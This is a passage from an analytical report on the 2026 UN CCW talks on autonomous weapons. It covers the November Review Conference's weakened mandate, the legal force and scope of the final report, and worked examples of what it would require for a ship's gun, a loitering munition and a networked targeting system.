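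The statement does not change the text for anyone else. It mainly gives Türkiye a defence if another government later argues that the 2026 consensus proved that a legal duty of human control exists, because Türkiye can show that it denied this before the adoption. A few days later, Panama made a statement in the opposite direction. It agreed that the elements are not binding, but said that for the same reason nobody may read them as weakening existing prohibitions or the duty to ensure accountability.

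### The Review Conference of November 2026

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore prepared a paper for the Review Conference on the options for further work, including simply continuing the talks. Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland ruled that option out. Panama said that if the conference extended the old kind of mandate, the group should meet for no more than five days, since it would only repeat itself.

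Two proposals for negotiations followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. According to Løvold, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of that period.

A dispute that Russia started over observers' rights disrupted the conference's first day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, the 98 included states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

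The wording then weakened in much the same way as in September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes through the last two days:

- By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed.
- On Friday afternoon a new version provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
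- Around two on Saturday morning, the text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that disappeared that night, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. These talks were also closed, so this account of who objected has the same weakness as the September accounts. The talks ended just before five in the morning, according to the Guardian's report, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises.

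The conference gave the expert group a mandate to elaborate an instrument, by consensus, in 2027 and 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The Swiss view has some basis. The 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. "Elaborate" can also mean serious drafting, as when the General Assembly used the verb in 2019 to set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the expert group does not know whether it is writing a treaty. The group's mandate also no longer mentions the prohibitions and restrictions that the two-tier approach requires.

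Supporters of a treaty have another route within the CCW, which Panama had suggested exploring. In an August paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained that under Article 8 of the convention any state can propose negotiations on a new protocol, and that a conference must follow if a majority of the parties, 65 or more, agree. Human Rights Watch had counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations by September. Some of them might not vote to start talks over Russian and American objections, since several had stressed the value of keeping the major military powers involved.

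States adopted a mandate that leaves the decision on legal form until the drafting is finished. The group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any one state will be able to block the protocol.

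## What the wording would require of armed forces

The control paragraphs of the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) start from a general requirement. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting that this was for control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". He said the report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and contains measures for this purpose. The measures left after the last night's cuts are a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations; limits on target types, duration and area; and a means of deactivating the weapon.

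Together, these paragraphs tie control to a result, the lawful use of the weapon. They do not appear to specify how much control is needed or the latest point at which it must be exercised. A commander could therefore argue after a lawful strike that she must have had enough control. This argument is weak because the requirement is meant to *ensure* compliance, and if a munition hits only tanks by luck, control did not ensure it. But in practice, critics would have little evidence of insufficient control until an attack went wrong.

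Other paragraphs cover the remaining stages of a weapon's life cycle. The Chair mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, and risk-reduction steps based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer refers to design and development and narrows the applicable law from international law in general to IHL.

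The narrower reference matters when armed forces use a weapon outside combat, for example to guard a border in peacetime. The ICRC pointed out in August that human rights law then permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Human rights treaties still bind the states that have joined them, but an officer who relied only on the agreed elements would get no guidance on these limits.

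### Legal force

The wording is not legally binding. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters in March, described the draft as non-binding, and adopting it did not make it a treaty. A state that disregards a "must" in the report breaks the law only if customary law, or a treaty the state has joined, contains the same duty.

Some verbs nevertheless became stronger. In the December 2025 text, states "should" conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons. By the afternoon of 4 September 2026, the verb was "must", according to Türkiye's list of paragraphs that used that word, which included the one on reviews as paragraph 37. The list also included paragraph 34, which, judging by the order of the paragraphs, was probably the requirement of control itself. The December text had used "is needed" for that requirement. Türkiye could accept "must" because it took the word to refer only to duties that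 a state already has.

On that reading, the effect of the report depends on which treaties a state has joined. Norway is a party to Additional Protocol I and must review new weapons under Article 36. The United States is not a party and reviews weapons under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. If both bought the same munition without a review, Norway would violate a treaty and the United States would depart from its own policy. Their obligations differ less on distinction, proportionality and precautions, because most of the content of those rules also binds states through customary law.

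### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging ..." without human intervention. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair put on record the group's understanding that a system's characterisation depends on what it can do, not on the purpose of its design or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them. Ireland had opposed adding "designed to" because it would create a loophole.

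The capability test covers weapons with more than one mode. If a crew normally approves each shot but can switch the weapon to fire by itself, the text applies to the weapon in both modes. This adds little burden for a crew that approves every shot, since such a crew will easily satisfy most of the control measures.

The characterisation also refers to engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. The Chair said that "is capable of" applies to the manner of engagement too, so a gun that could shoot down a piloted aircraft is covered even while it fires only at missiles, which have no crew.

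The text does not cover a weapon if people have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Several delegations were worried about this exclusion on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the weapon operates and the more ground it covers. It supported a Brazilian proposal that, as Panama described it, would refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which in its view made clear that a human had determined each target in the group.

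Suppose scouts find a tank company in open country at noon, and a munition sent to attack it arrives at half past one. By then the company has driven into a town. An army could say that the text did not cover the munition because the commander had chosen a specific group of targets. The Chair's recorded reading does not mention the passage of time and seems to allow this argument. New Zealand wanted a narrow reading under which the exclusion would not exempt such weapons from other relevant safeguards. IHL applies in any case, so the commander would still have to take feasible steps to check where the tanks were.

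In EJIL: Talk!, Sari criticises the words "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean components that a weapon cannot work without. A military weather station can supply data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not be part of the weapon. The new wording allows a much looser link between components. Combined with the capability test, it could cover a sensor or an analysis program simply because that component *could* help to find a target. Parties to Additional Protocol I might then have to review equipment that nobody had considered a weapon. Sari does not necessarily regard this breadth as a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

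The Chair told the group that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and only avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. New Zealand had also said that what mattered was whether the components operated together to enable identification, selection and engagement. These statements support a narrower reading that excludes the weather station. They are less helpful for a network whose sensor, software and launcher can change from one strike to the next, because a reviewer has no fixed list of parts to examine.

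### Three versions applied to three weapons

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) prepared scenarios to show what general phrases require in particular operations. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) presents them as realistic settings for the use of autonomous weapons. According to UNODA, the scenarios come with questions about IHL, and UNIDIR scheduled four morning workshops on them for delegates during the last session of talks.

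The table compares what three versions of the text would require in three hypothetical operations. The entries are for a state that follows every recommendation, since otherwise no version would require anything beyond existing law.

| Operation | November 2024 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode against missiles | Allowed if the crew's control suits the context | Allowed, with a limit on engagements | Allowed, without that limit |
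| Munition searching 100 square kilometres for two hours | Banned if it operates without appropriate human control | Banned if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects | Neither ban; limits on targets, time and area |
| Network selecting targets for weeks, with software updates | Banned if it operates without appropriate human control | Human approval of major changes by the system; review of major updates | Neither safeguard |

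All three versions also leave the general rules of IHL in place, including the ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

### The ship's gun

A frigate on the open sea expects an attack by anti-ship missiles. Its captain switches the ship's Phalanx gun to automatic mode.

She has to decide whether the threat justifies this mode, which directions the gun may cover, and when to switch it off. She also needs to know whether civilian aircraft or boats could come within range. The operators watch the radar and can stop the gun, though they may not have time once a missile is a few seconds away. They could easily have several minutes if an airliner strays towards the area.

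The result is nearly the same under all three versions. Under the November 2024 wording, these decisions would probably count as context-appropriate control. The December text's limit on engagements would not hinder the captain, who could set it high. That text also called for a "defined perimeter", which a navy would presumably treat as an area that moves with the ship.

The versions lead to different results if the captain leaves the gun in automatic mode while entering a busy port. Under the November version, a critic could have invoked the ban on employing a weapon without appropriate control, even if the gun never fired. Under either later version, the critic would need to show a breach of a general rule, such as a failure to take precautions, or point to a recommendation that the captain had ignored.

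Buyers would need to check that the gun has separate modes, adjustable firing sectors and a reliable way to stop it. The gun has been in service for decades, so legal reviewers may have nothing to do unless the navy buys software that lets it attack small, fast boats. Boats carry people, and a fishing boat is easier to mistake for an attack boat than an airliner is for a missile. The December recommendation on reviewing modified weapons would have covered this upgrade. Without that recommendation, the navy's lawyers would have to decide whether the upgrade makes the gun a new weapon.

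### The loitering munition

Suppose a commander wants a munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and destroy the first armoured vehicle it finds. That vehicle could be an army ambulance or a peacekeepers' vehicle, and IHL normally protects both. Before launch, someone must therefore narrow the target profile to exclude such vehicles or establish that none are in the area.

The choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose an area contains 10 enemy armoured vehicles and 400 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles but mistakes 0.5 per cent of the civilian ones for armour. A munition that scanned every vehicle once would, on average, make nine correct matches (10 × 0.9) and two false ones (400 × 0.005). If it strikes the first match, and each of the 11 is equally likely to come first, the chance that it strikes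 a civilian vehicle is 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

Now suppose scouts report that all 10 enemy vehicles are in a strip of 10 square kilometres with only 40 civilian vehicles. With the same software, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.2, and the chance that a strike hits a civilian vehicle falls to 0.2/9.2, or about 2 per cent.

The commander therefore needs recent information about civilian traffic as well as the munition's test results. She should search the strip if she can, and shorten the flight if traffic will increase during the second hour. If the munition has a video link, the operators should watch it and know who is allowed to call off the strike. They also need to know what the software tends to confuse with armour.

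The example means that a legal reviewer cannot use a single error rate to justify unconditional approval. The reviewer could approve the munition for areas with little civilian traffic and prohibit its use elsewhere. Mexico similarly said on 2 September that reviews serve to identify in advance the conditions necessary for a weapon to be compatible with IHL, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) transcript. It also wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

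The army has to buy weapons that let crews meet those conditions. Crews cannot confine the search to a strip if the munition accepts only a large circular area, and they cannot call off a strike without a radio link. Even if the final report no longer refers to design, its measure on deactivation still affects what an army should buy.

The versions differ more for this weapon than for the ship's gun, especially in three situations:

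- **Unknown effects.** Snow falls, and nobody has tested the munition in snow. The December ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects might have applied. Under the final report, a critic has only the general rules.
- **Another target.** The commander orders a search for civilian lorries that the enemy uses to carry ammunition. On the ICRC's reading, the December restriction to "military objects" advised against this. The final report does not appear to contain the restriction, so the commander could proceed if she complied with IHL.
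- **Another area.** The munition finds no armour and moves its search area by itself. The final report has lost the December rule on such changes, but it still provides for a limit on area. A critic could reasonably say that the army had set no real limit if the munition was free to move it.

The November ban could have applied in all three situations, depending on what "context-appropriate" control required. This helped critics but made it harder for commanders, who would have had to judge before launch whether they had enough control.

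### The networked system

An army connects radars, drones, analysis software and missile launchers into a network and uses it for four weeks against enemy artillery and air defences. The software ranks possible targets, assigns a launcher to each and fires unless an officer stops it. The manufacturer sends an update every week.

The characterisation covers this network, even if the army sets the software to wait for approval before each strike, because the network could act without approval. The legal reviewer first has to decide what the weapon consists of. If one of the radars also serves civilian air traffic control, for example, the reviewer would have to answer Sari's question about loosely connected components.

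None of the three versions sets a maximum duration, so four weeks is not automatically too long. But an assessment made on the first day may not account for refugees who start using a road on the tenth. To make the limit on duration meaningful, the commander could approve the area and target types for one day at a time and require a new assessment before each renewal. The final report does not explicitly require this, but IHL already requires constant care to spare civilians, which supports this approach.

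The commander also needs enough staff. If the network proposes 50 strikes a day and a careful check takes 20 minutes, the checks take nearly 17 hours a day, which is too much for one officer. The text does not require a separate check of every target, but an army that relies on officers to stop bad strikes must give them time to recognise one. Officers also need to hand over what they know at the end of each shift, or the chain of command will be only a formality.

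The network could also change during the four weeks, by learning from combat or through the manufacturer's weekly updates. The December provisions on mission changes and modified weapons covered both kinds of change, but the final report includes neither provision. A government could therefore say that the fourth update needed no review.

Reviewing every update in full would be impractical, because it would mean repeating thousands of trials each week. Reviewers could instead run each update on a fixed set of recorded scenes and compare the results with those of the previous version. A security patch that changed no target selections could go straight into service, but an update that caused the network to classify more lorries as rocket launchers would have to wait for a review.

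This only works if the army controls when it installs updates, which the purchase contract must settle. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argues that states put the conditions for lawful use into practice during procurement. According to UNODA's summary of a SIPRI event in March 2026, this is when states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that a system meets its requirements, a process called assurance. SIPRI also examined how states are adapting procurement to adopt military AI faster. Speed creates a risk, because an army that buys the network before deciding on its controls may find that the manufacturer never built them.

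A sensible contract would let the army delay or reverse an update, keep old versions of the software, and record which version selected each target. The final report's accountability measures give the army some reason to ask for these records. But states removed the explicit reference to traceability, so the army can no longer cite agreed wording on the subject if a supplier wants to leave the records out.

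If the army adds people to the network's target list, a soldier whom the software has selected may surrender or be wounded before the missile arrives. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of violating IHL. States do not appear to have added the ban it wanted on such weapons, so commanders would have to rely on the existing protection of wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom a network may be unable to recognise.

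### Whether the final wording changes anything

A sceptic could say the final wording changes nothing for a state that follows IHL. Such a state already attacks only lawful targets, takes feasible precautions and, if it has joined Additional Protocol I, reviews new weapons. On Türkiye's reading, every "must" in the text repeats one of those duties, and the rest is advice.

The captain's case supports this objection, because a competent navy would take the same precautions without the report. The munition's case is less clear. IHL requires people to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but it does not expressly require an army to buy munitions with a recall link or a timer. The measure on deactivation covers what the equipment can do, so a law-abiding state that bought munitions with neither mechanism would have to make a change, but only if it chose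 to follow the measure, which is a recommendation.

The ICRC shares part of the sceptic's concern. It proposed its two additional rules, on people and on military objects, so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL. The final report adopted neither rule, as far as the reported changes show, and the report's remaining additions are modest.

Supporters can reply that agreed detail is useful even when it creates no new duty. "Take feasible precautions" gives a reviewer little to check in a design, whereas "limit the duration and area" leads to specific questions about the controls. Allies that share weapons can use the same questions. This reply is convincing for states that conduct serious reviews, but a non-binding list is unlikely to persuade other governments to start reviewing their weapons. Even when a state does conduct reviews, outsiders may never learn what the reviewers asked.

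Agreed wording also tends to last. The limits in the group's 2023 report reappeared in the text adopted in 2026. Negotiators in 2027 can reuse the new elements of that text in the same way, and a state that opposes time limits will have to explain why it accepted them in 2026.

Deleted wording can also affect how governments interpret the text. When the Chair explained the characterisation, he cited the group's decision not to adopt tests based on purpose or function. A government could similarly argue that the group had considered requiring human approval of changes to a mission and decided against it. That inference would be doubtful because the final bargaining took place in private and one determined objector was enough to get wording deleted. Until states agree on when to review modified weapons, lawyers who have to clear weekly software updates will depend on their own governments'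 rules.
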